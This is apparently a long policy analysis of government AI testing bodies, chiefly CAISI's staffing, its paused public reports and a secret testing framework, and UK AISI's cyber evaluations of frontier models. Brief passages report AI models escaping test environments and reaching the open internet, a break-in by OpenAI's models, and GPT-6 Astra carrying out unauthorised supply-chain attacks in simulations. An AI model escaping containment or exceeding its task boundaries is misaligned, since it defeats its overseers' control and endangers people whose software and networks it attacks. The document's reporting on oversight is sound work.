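About 40 people is a reasonable central estimate for CAISI. It covers hacking, chemistry, biology, agent security, general capabilities and foreign models, so an even split would put six or seven people on each subject. Each million dollars it spends on computing could otherwise pay about four people. Guest researchers paid by their own institutions would raise the number, and the loan would add about 20 people while it lasted.

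UK AISI, by contrast, could employ a hundred specialists on its highest ordinary salary for about £16.7 million a year including pension contributions, roughly a quarter of its budget. Other overheads would add to that cost, but the institute would still have a lot left for support staff, computing and research grants.

### Pay, contracts and speed

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
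| Posted pay | $121,785–$197,200 (early 2026) | £65,000–£145,000 (September 2026) | $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed (autumn 2025) |
| Contract | Extendable up to four years (2026) | Direct employment or secondment (2026) | One year, extendable to six in total (2026) |
| Who can apply | US citizens | Potentially any nationality | EU citizens who know two EU languages |
| Workplace | Washington or San Francisco, in person | London or six other places, partly remote | Brussels |

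The UK's AI Security Institute tops up civil service pay. In its *Misuse Red Team* posting, which closed in September 2026, the highest level has a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The institute also pays 28.97 per cent of the base salary, excluding the allowance, into the employee's pension. The EU has found it harder to make exceptions to its pay rules. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales left the AI Office little room to compete with companies.

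Nationality rules may matter as much as pay. Xander Davies, who helps lead the British team that attacks models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. The EU AI Office could not have hired him at any salary, because it can recruit only EU citizens. Many of Europe's AI specialists have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. CAISI's citizenship rule is less of a handicap because so much of the industry is American, and its San Francisco office puts it close to the companies, but the rule still excludes every foreign researcher working there. The EU and the United States both have a security reason for such rules, but Britain makes do with background checks and requires higher clearances only for some roles.

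The AI Office also hires slowly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs during the several months it took to process their applications. The Office closed applications for its lead scientific adviser in December 2024 and had still not filled the post the following autumn. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) set an application deadline of 8 September 2026 for jobs that would open at various times in 2027. Applicants go into a database, and those who match a vacancy may have to sit a multiple-choice test before receiving a contract offer. At least two AI Office staff left for UK AISI in 2025, though one of the Office's early safety specialists had come from there.

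NIST used "direct-hire authority" in a 2026 posting for a research scientist at CAISI. This authority lets an agency short of candidates appoint a qualified person without ranking all the applicants or giving preference to military veterans. It is of little use to CAISI at the moment, because NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams and says that each "is not hiring at this time".

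Governments can also borrow people. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits as well as job applications. One CAISI team takes part in a research associateship programme run by the National Academies, which takes applications twice a year. UK AISI accepts secondees, who work at the institute by arrangement with another employer. It also has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. Borrowed staff are cheap and can bring rare skills, but they usually leave and take what they have learned with them.

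### Why specialists accept lower pay

Many of UK AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, according to The New York Times, and some describe the job as a government "tour of duty". They believe the work matters and that the state should be doing it. These accounts come only from people who took the job, so they don't show how many others declined because of the salary.

The job also has attractions that a company would struggle to match. UK AISI promises its researchers access to several frontier models before release, so they may see unreleased models from rival developers rather than from just one. The institute also offers freedom from "product pressure", a direct line to the prime minister's office, and money for conferences and outside collaborations.

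UK AISI and CAISI both feature publishing prominently in their job advertisements. UK AISI lists opportunities to publish among its benefits, although The New York Times notes that the institute keeps much of its research private. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 notice, included "research papers for publication" in the work of CAISI's Applied Systems team. The 2026 posting for the same team listed writing research publications as a duty and required applicants to have a record of peer-reviewed work.

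These requirements select for people who care about publishing, who may mind more than most if they later have to stop. At the end of September 2026, the careers page still listed peer-reviewed papers among the team's output, after members of Congress had begun to ask why the center's reports no longer appeared.

### What permission to publish is worth

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999), a study of biologists, gives an idea of how much pay scientists will give up to be allowed to publish. It addresses a problem with simple salary comparisons across the profession, which can make freedom look as if it costs nothing because the best scientists tend to get both high pay and more freedom.

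Stern solved this by comparing different offers made to the same person. If a biologist is offered $60,000 by a firm that allows publication and $80,000 by one that forbids it, her ability cannot explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases.

Between June 1998 and June 1999 Stern collected data from 107 biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent jobs, most of them finishing postdoctoral posts. They had 223 offers between them. After removing jobs outside research and people with only one offer, Stern had 166 offers to 66 people, and 123 of the offers had enough detail for the salary analysis. In its simplest form the model is

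ln wᵢⱼ = θᵢ + γSᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the salary that employer *j* offers scientist *i*. The term θᵢ captures everything about the scientist that stays the same from one offer to the next, including ability. Sᵢⱼ is 1 if the employer allows publication and 0 if it does not, γ is the effect of that permission on pay, and εᵢⱼ is whatever is left over.

Permission to publish had almost no measurable effect on pay (γ = 0.03) when the estimate left out θᵢ, the term for differences between individual scientists. When Stern included θᵢ, γ was −0.27, which means that jobs allowing publication paid about 24 per cent less. He summarises this as an average discount of 25 per cent. The result held after allowing for bonuses, stock options, promotion prospects and the type of employer. The 2004 journal version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* reports the same negative relationship.

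The estimate is uncertain because more than 90 per cent of the research jobs allowed publication, so it depends on perhaps a dozen offers that did not. When Stern left out university jobs, the effect shrank and became only marginally significant. Stern also could not separate the value of being allowed to publish from the value of being rewarded for it. The subjects were biologists in the late 1990s, with average offers of a little over $60,000, whereas an AI engineer who has never written a paper may not care about publishing at all.

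Still, if people accept 25 per cent less pay in order to publish, as the study suggests, an employer that stops letting them publish would have to raise their pay by a third to compensate, because 1 / 0.75 is about 1.33. Pay for a CAISI scientist in the middle of the posted range would have to rise from about $159,500 to $213,000, which is above the top of the range. Even if NIST could pay that much, $10 million would employ about 34 specialists instead of 42, assuming other costs per person stayed the same.

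An employer that cannot raise pay should expect some people to leave and fewer good ones to apply. The people it most wants to keep may leave first. In a preliminary check, Stern found that the scientists employers valued most were somewhat more likely to take jobs that allowed publication. The study measured choices between job offers, though, not how employees respond when an employer changes the terms after they have joined. An employee halfway through a project they believe in might stay, while one with a standing offer from a company might leave over a loss of less than 25 per cent.

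Stern also argues that organisations that take part in open science may learn of other people's discoveries earlier and in more detail. An employer that ends publication could lose some of this advantage even if all its staff stayed.

### Three directors and an acting one

CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had retention problems well before anyone stopped it from publishing. In February 2025 news organisations reported that the Trump administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. The plan targeted staff on probation, which typically lasts for the first year in a US agency job. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, pointed out that this covered most of the institute's staff because the institute was so new. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced two weeks earlier that she was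 leaving.

The institute survived, but anyone thinking of joining now knew that new employees were the easiest to fire. CAISI's 2026 job posting offered little reassurance to people who would have to give up a secure and much better-paid job. It said a new employee might have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job would end unless the government certified in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest".

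In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, then replaced him within days. Transformer says the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of hostility towards Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also says he lost the post because of his ties to the company.

The department gave a milder account. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. In that version, the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join. The accounts differ on whether he had started, and the official gave no reason for the change. The explanation in the press is plausible because Anthropic was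 then in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026), but the department's April statement had presented Fall as the next director and mentioned no time limit. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent one within weeks. In early November, the AP reported that the department still had not done so and that other staff had left.

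In October the White House planned to take three more of the center's senior people. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. The move could give their findings more influence, which CAISI badly lacked in June. But losing three leaders will weaken a center that has perhaps 40 specialists and has stopped hiring, even if the three keep working for the government.

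None of this proves that the limits on publication drove anyone out. The AP did not say why people left, and by then staff had several reasons to go: unstable leadership, little influence over decisions, and jobs elsewhere that would pay many times more. Separating these causes would require knowing who left, when they decided to leave and where they went.

Government evaluators outside the US have also had leadership vacancies. UK AISI has had an interim director since September 2025, and the AI Office was still looking for a head of its safety unit that autumn. CAISI differs in that political officials dropped a technical leader within days of choosing him. A bill in Congress would write the center's role into law, and the bill's supporters hope that more stability would make recruitment easier.

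### Hiring from the companies under test

The case against Burns, if it was about conflicts of interest at all, applies to many of the best evaluators. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. The EU AI Office recruited one of its safety specialists from Google. Most people learn how frontier models work at the companies that develop them, so a government that refused to hire from those companies would have to train its testers largely from scratch.

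The danger is regulatory capture, in which a public body gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees. Money is the most obvious way this can happen. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026. Hogarth called the decision to sell "expensive" and told The New York Times that, with a mortgage to pay, it had not been trivial.

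Selling the shares removes the conflict, but the example shows why some people with the right knowledge might decline the job. CAISI's 2026 posting required new staff to disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and every year after. The disclosures are confidential, so the public has to trust NIST to act on them. The European Commission tells applicants that its AI Office posts are subject to conflict-of-interest rules.

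Conflicts of interest from future jobs are harder to manage than those from old shares. A tour of duty assumes that people will return to industry, and contracts that end after four or six years make that likely. A tester who hopes to work for OpenAI in two years has a reason to go easy on it, but also a reason to impress it by finding a serious flaw. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times, so its staff's company backgrounds have not stopped them from looking hard. Those findings are weaker evidence of whether they would press a former employer to delay a release.

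Burns had only recently left Anthropic, which was a reasonable argument against the top job. A director is involved in everything, and Burns would have had to stay out of decisions about one of the five American developers that had testing agreements with CAISI by May. The same conflict is much easier to manage for an ordinary member of staff, because a colleague can take over the Anthropic work. But press accounts attribute Burns's removal to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Excluding people for that reason doesn't make a testing center neutral, because the government loses the specialists who know one company's models best and keeps those who came from its rivals.

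Governments can guard against most of these conflicts of interest without refusing to hire anyone. They can require new staff to sell their shares in AI companies, and keep them from testing a former employer's models for a year or two. Making evaluators wait before they join a company whose models they have tested would most directly address the risk that they favor a possible future employer. It would also be the hardest rule to get recruits to accept, since it would temporarily bar them from the kind of jobs they left to join the government.

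## What was the US testing center stopped from doing in 2026?

On 9 June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Nobody has published the instruction. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and the White House neither confirmed nor denied the story. Two members of Congress later wrote to the administration about the pause, but both cited the Journal, so their letters do not confirm it independently.

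The table shows how good the evidence is for each main event. "CISA" in the table is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. It is a different body from CAISI.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By 11 May | The Commerce Department takes down its page on new testing agreements | Documented; reason unknown |
| 2 June | The president puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of classified tests of hacking ability | Documented |
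| 9 June (date of report) | Officials tell CAISI to pause public reports | Unnamed sources; exact wording and end date unknown |
| 17 and 23 July | CAISI publishes assessments of two Chinese models | Documented |
| 30 October | The government refuses to release its framework for testing models | Documented |
| 8 November (date of report) | CAISI officials receive a request to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |
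| No date | Limits on staff meetings, travel or contact with companies | No reliable report |

### The missing page

CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Six days later the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website. The link led to an error message that afternoon and later to CAISI's general site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment.

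The deletion does not seem to have ended the agreements. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that the center was still operating and that the link now led to the center's website. It also reported that several federal officials had publicly questioned whether the government should have early access to frontier models, because foreign spies might target that access. This concern could explain a decision to limit the agreements, but not the deletion of an announcement that the press had already covered.

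The president was also due to sign an order on AI testing that month. He postponed it hours before the planned announcement, CyberScoop reported.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, Trump signed a version with a shorter testing window, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its section on frontier models puts three officials in charge: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of CISA. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks.

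One was to create a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests of how well AI models can hack. The government uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The order does not define that term or set a threshold, and leaves the decision to the NSA's director, who must consult other officials. The government may share its assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention sharing them with the public.

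The other task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model counts as covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. Those 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which itself comes before the public release, so the public might wait much longer than a month after the government first sees a model. The order also says that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a mandatory licence or permit for AI models.

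The order does not mention CAISI. The three leaders must consult several officials, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. Four weeks earlier, NIST had described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems.

The order does not stop CAISI from testing models or publishing the results. The classified tests cover only hacking, so the order gives no reason to keep CAISI's findings on biology or chemistry secret.

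The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The NSA is an obvious choice to lead secret tests of hacking ability. CISA was in a much weaker position to help. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

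The order also provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found it unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmarks. CAISI already had people who did that kind of work.

### The reported pause

According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, the pause would last while the administration implemented the new order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

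They also described a struggle over who controls testing. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, while some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The pause may therefore have had as much to do with that struggle as with fear of misuse. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". No official has publicly given a reason for the pause.

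It is not known whether anyone put the instruction in writing, whether it covered foreign models, or what would end it. It is also unclear whether it applied to CAISI's work on testing methods. In early June, NIST's list of CAISI updates included documents on the statistics of AI evaluations and on lessons from workshops with practitioners. Neither is a report on a particular model, so an instruction about model reviews may not have affected this kind of work.

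### What CAISI published afterwards

CAISI released at least two evaluations after the Journal's story, both of Chinese models. It published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July. On 23 July, it and UK AISI published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their results before that date. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a few tests because of how the evaluators had to access the model.

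On the ExploitBench hacking benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent six days earlier, and the joint assessment does not explain the difference. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

The evaluators also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

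The simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network if someone gives it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The closed American models ran without their outer safeguards, so the comparison does not show what an ordinary user could do with them.

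Both July reports also contained results for American models. Concern about Mythos had reportedly helped to prompt the pause, yet within six weeks the GLM-5.2 assessment gave hacking scores for Mythos Preview. Probably the pause did not cover reports on Chinese models, or someone made an exception for them, but no official has said so.

In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center had stopped publishing its research. The AP wrote that Congress began asking in August why the reports had suddenly stopped, but a senator had complained in June, and the center published two evaluations in July and updated the second on 12 August. The AP does seem to be right about the autumn, since the Kimi K3 assessment appears to be the center's latest public evaluation. The center helped to develop the DualChem chemistry benchmark, which came out in October, but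 Scale AI published it.

These dates fit poorly with a pause that was supposed to last while the administration carried out the June order. The testing framework was due on 1 August, and CAISI published two evaluations before that date and apparently none after it. The center had lost its director by then and later lost other staff, so the lack of publications in the autumn may have had causes other than an instruction to pause.

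### How many of the 40 evaluations were public

The public saw few of CAISI's evaluations even before June. When CAISI announced its new agreements in May, it had completed more than 40 evaluations but did not list them. About five full reports are known to have been public by then. Two covered joint tests with the British institute in late 2024, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1.

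CAISI published the other three later: an evaluation of several DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025, another evaluation on 12 December, and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found V4 Pro to be the most capable Chinese model it had assessed. If these five are the only full reports, the public had seen fewer than one in eight of CAISI's evaluations.

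The true share may be even lower. The announcement refers to "more than 40 such evaluations" after a sentence about testing under agreements with developers. If the figure counts only those tests, it leaves out the tests of Chinese models, which CAISI could download without an agreement. Only the two reports from 2024 would then count, and the share would be less than one in twenty.

Some other findings reached the public through the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, described flaws that CAISI had found in their products. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with those two companies did not provide for public transparency about the tests. A pause on reports about unreleased American models would therefore have stopped something CAISI had rarely done since 2024.

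### Meetings, travel and contact with companies

No reliable report says CAISI's staff were told to limit outside meetings, travel or contact with companies. Accounts of the June instruction mention restrictions only on public reports.

Some outside contact continued. CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic in June, and the center tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July. Its agreements with developers would also be hard to carry out if staff could not talk to them. So there was no complete ban on outside contact, but there may have been narrower limits, such as a rule that staff need permission to speak at conferences.

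The two former officials who spoke to the AP in November asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions for people still working at the center. Their request is a reason to suspect that current staff feel pressure to stay quiet, but it is not evidence of a rule about meetings.

### Two letters from Congress

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected first. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the administration's efforts to secure critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that public findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the other agencies and publish "to the extent possible".

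Budd also wrote that the June order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but the order's wording is ambiguous. One sentence covers both the threshold for covered models and the sharing of assessments, and the next gives "such a determination" to the director. That phrase more naturally refers to deciding which models are covered. If Budd is right, the head of the agency that helps run the secret tests also decides what researchers may learn from them.

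The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments came out three to four weeks after Budd's letter. They were the kind of report he had praised, but there is no evidence that his letter prompted them.

Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), had a narrower complaint about what those reports left out. On 13 August, he wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

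CAISI had published such results before. Its December 2025 evaluation included a "CCP alignment score", which NIST defines as the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agrees with when answering a set of questions. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models had used fewer questions, so the two reports' scores are not directly comparable.

The July reports support Khanna's complaint. In its full GLM-5.2 report, CAISI (2026) gives its scope as capabilities, security and safeguards, and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only hacking. But it is unclear whether CAISI withheld censorship results or never ran the tests, and nobody has shown that the June instruction caused the omission. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to research the subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves officials a lot of discretion. Security is a weak reason for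 leaving these results out, since a censorship score would not help anyone build a weapon or break into a network.

Khanna asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He also asked for the reasons for the deleted page, the pause on reports and the changes of director, and set a deadline of 1 September for answers. He thought the matter had become more urgent because Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment in August and reached the open internet.

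### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An unnamed White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but told reporters that this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. Two days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI.

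Some companies had already seen the framework. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the government to publish the text. Companies that know the rules can plan their tests and releases around them, which gives them an advantage over smaller rivals that have to guess what the rules are.

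On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, to ask four agencies for the framework. The agencies were the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that handles export controls. The cyber director's office replied that limited resources would delay its answer beyond 20 days. Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September.

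Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that the government had built a secret system for deciding which models companies may release, when, and to whom. It cites the June export-control order, which gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply. A company that saw what happened to Anthropic might not feel free to refuse to take part in the framework, even though the administration describes it as voluntary and the executive order rules out mandatory licensing.

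Protect Democracy wanted a quick answer because developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each release may involve decisions under rules the public cannot see. Congress also had to decide whether to extend legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. The White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws, on 14 July, and the clearinghouse depends on those protections.

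The complaint also contrasts the government's secrecy with the response to the July break-in by OpenAI's models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published their own analysis the same day. Without the framework, researchers trying to prevent another break-in could not know whether the government's review tests for the same failure.

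The lawsuit would not restore CAISI's public reports even if Protect Democracy won. The group wants the rules for testing and access, not the test results, and it said it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It also did not sue NIST. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as covering certain models whose code is not public, while both models that CAISI reported on in July were Chinese and either open-weight or soon to be.

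By 15 September the government had sent Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). A court filing that day narrowed the request to the framework's text, the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The text was still unpublished, as CBS News (2026) had reported five days earlier.

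On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found. It did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter and an attached index, which lists each record without revealing its contents. There were 30 records, totalling 60 pages:

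- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming trusted partners cleared to receive a model before release.

The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, the confidentiality of business information, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. The claim about business information applies to the 28 messages because the government took the partners' names from confidential customer lists.

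The national security claim is harder to reconcile with what the White House said in August. The exemption covers classified information, but an official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claims as of early November.

In the index, the messages naming trusted partners are dated from 25 June to 17 September. The framework is dated 31 July, so the government was already choosing who would get early access about five weeks before it finished the rules.

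### The reporting line to the White House

The AP's November story added a new concern about CAISI's independence. Two former government officials said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the AP did not name. If the White House also carried out its October plan to take on three of the center's senior people, some of them may now answer to Cairncross, who reportedly helped stop the center's public reports.

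Critics worry that the White House could politicize decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and could change or tone down the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the AP that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. The AP's story gives no example of anyone altering a finding.

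Others think the change could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Their case is reasonable, given how little influence the center seems to have had in June. But closer contact with officials could also make it easier for them to suppress an unwelcome result, and if the center published nothing, outsiders would have little chance of noticing.

This is harder to judge under an informal arrangement, because no public document specifies who may see, change or withhold the center's findings. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. It said Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his council of science advisers for a report on the technology's risks.

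## What is lost, and what is protected, when test results are not published?

CAISI appears to have published no evaluation of its own since the summer of 2026, but its British counterpart, UK AISI, still publishes, and some of its most serious findings concern American models. On 1 December, it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the best-defended simulated company network it had built. The reaction showed who uses such a report and for what, and the report is also a test case for whether a government can describe a dangerous ability without teaching anyone to use it.

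### What Britain disclosed about two American models

In UK AISI's earlier tests of this kind, the designers planted a weak route for the model to find. The new network, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted route, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models had to find their own way in without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

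| Model | Runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

UK AISI also disclosed several facts that weaken the result, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists them. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended, though no login details. No security team was watching the network, so the test did not measure whether a model could avoid detection. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks, and UK AISI cannot quantify how much harder it is than the network that Mythos Preview completed in April. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

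The models also ran without their safeguards against hacking, so a member of the public using the released version would get much less help. Readers have to rely on the company for evidence of how strong those safeguards are. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The results also lack a comparison with other developers' models. UK AISI had not yet run those on Zero Energy, so nobody can tell from this test whether OpenAI's are unusual. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits a team rather than named individuals. Press accounts describe the break-ins only in general terms, saying that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen a model do this in its simulated networks before.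 It calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks the models can probably do more than it has published.

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. On 17 November OpenAI published its safety documentation, which rated the model "Critical" for hacking, the company's highest level. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. UK AISI's report supported the rating two weeks later. That support is useful because a company could have reasons to rate its model too high, to advertise the model's power, or too low, to avoid awkward questions about releasing it.

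### Who uses a published result

In response to the findings, the NCSC immediately told British organisations that any assessment of hacking risks from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It also advised them to disconnect from the internet any systems that did not need it and to patch flaws within hours of finding them, according to *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题*, an article by 陈 (2026) for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The NCSC had reviewed the network's design and could have learned the result privately, but it could hardly have persuaded thousands of companies to pay for such fast repairs while keeping the reason secret.

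People who defend computer networks also need to know how long they have before similar abilities appear in open-weight models, which nobody can monitor or withdraw. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. If that gap held, an open-weight model as capable at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about March and June 2027. UK AISI cautions that this estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the largest recent jumps.

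A government team had measured a longer lag, six to ten months, for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It kept that figure internal until 2026, so a hospital planning its defences in 2025 had to guess at it.

When test results are not published, buyers lose a check on the seller's claims. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it praised the model's skill at "respecting task boundaries", as Gooding recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people build into their own products, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A company about to give GPT-6 Astra access to its code would want to read both accounts.

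Other government agencies can sometimes get results privately, but only if the testers know to send them. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) describes a series of weekly hackathons, prompted in part by UK AISI's published evaluations, in which specialists used frontier models to search the government's public code for flaws. The two bodies warned that tests in artificial settings give a limited picture, since a model with a high score may still be poor at finding and fixing real flaws. They could compare the published scores with what happened in practice, which the testers themselves cannot easily do.

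Members of Congress can ask for classified briefings, so they may lose less information than others do. But they cannot quote those briefings in a debate or use them to justify a law to voters. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) proposes that Congress hold investigations and hearings on AI risks and use the evidence to write binding cybersecurity standards. It also predicts that government testers and developers will sometimes disagree about how serious a flaw is, and notes that under a voluntary system the developer could apparently release the model anyway. If the testers' findings are secret, legislators will hear about such a dispute mainly from the company.

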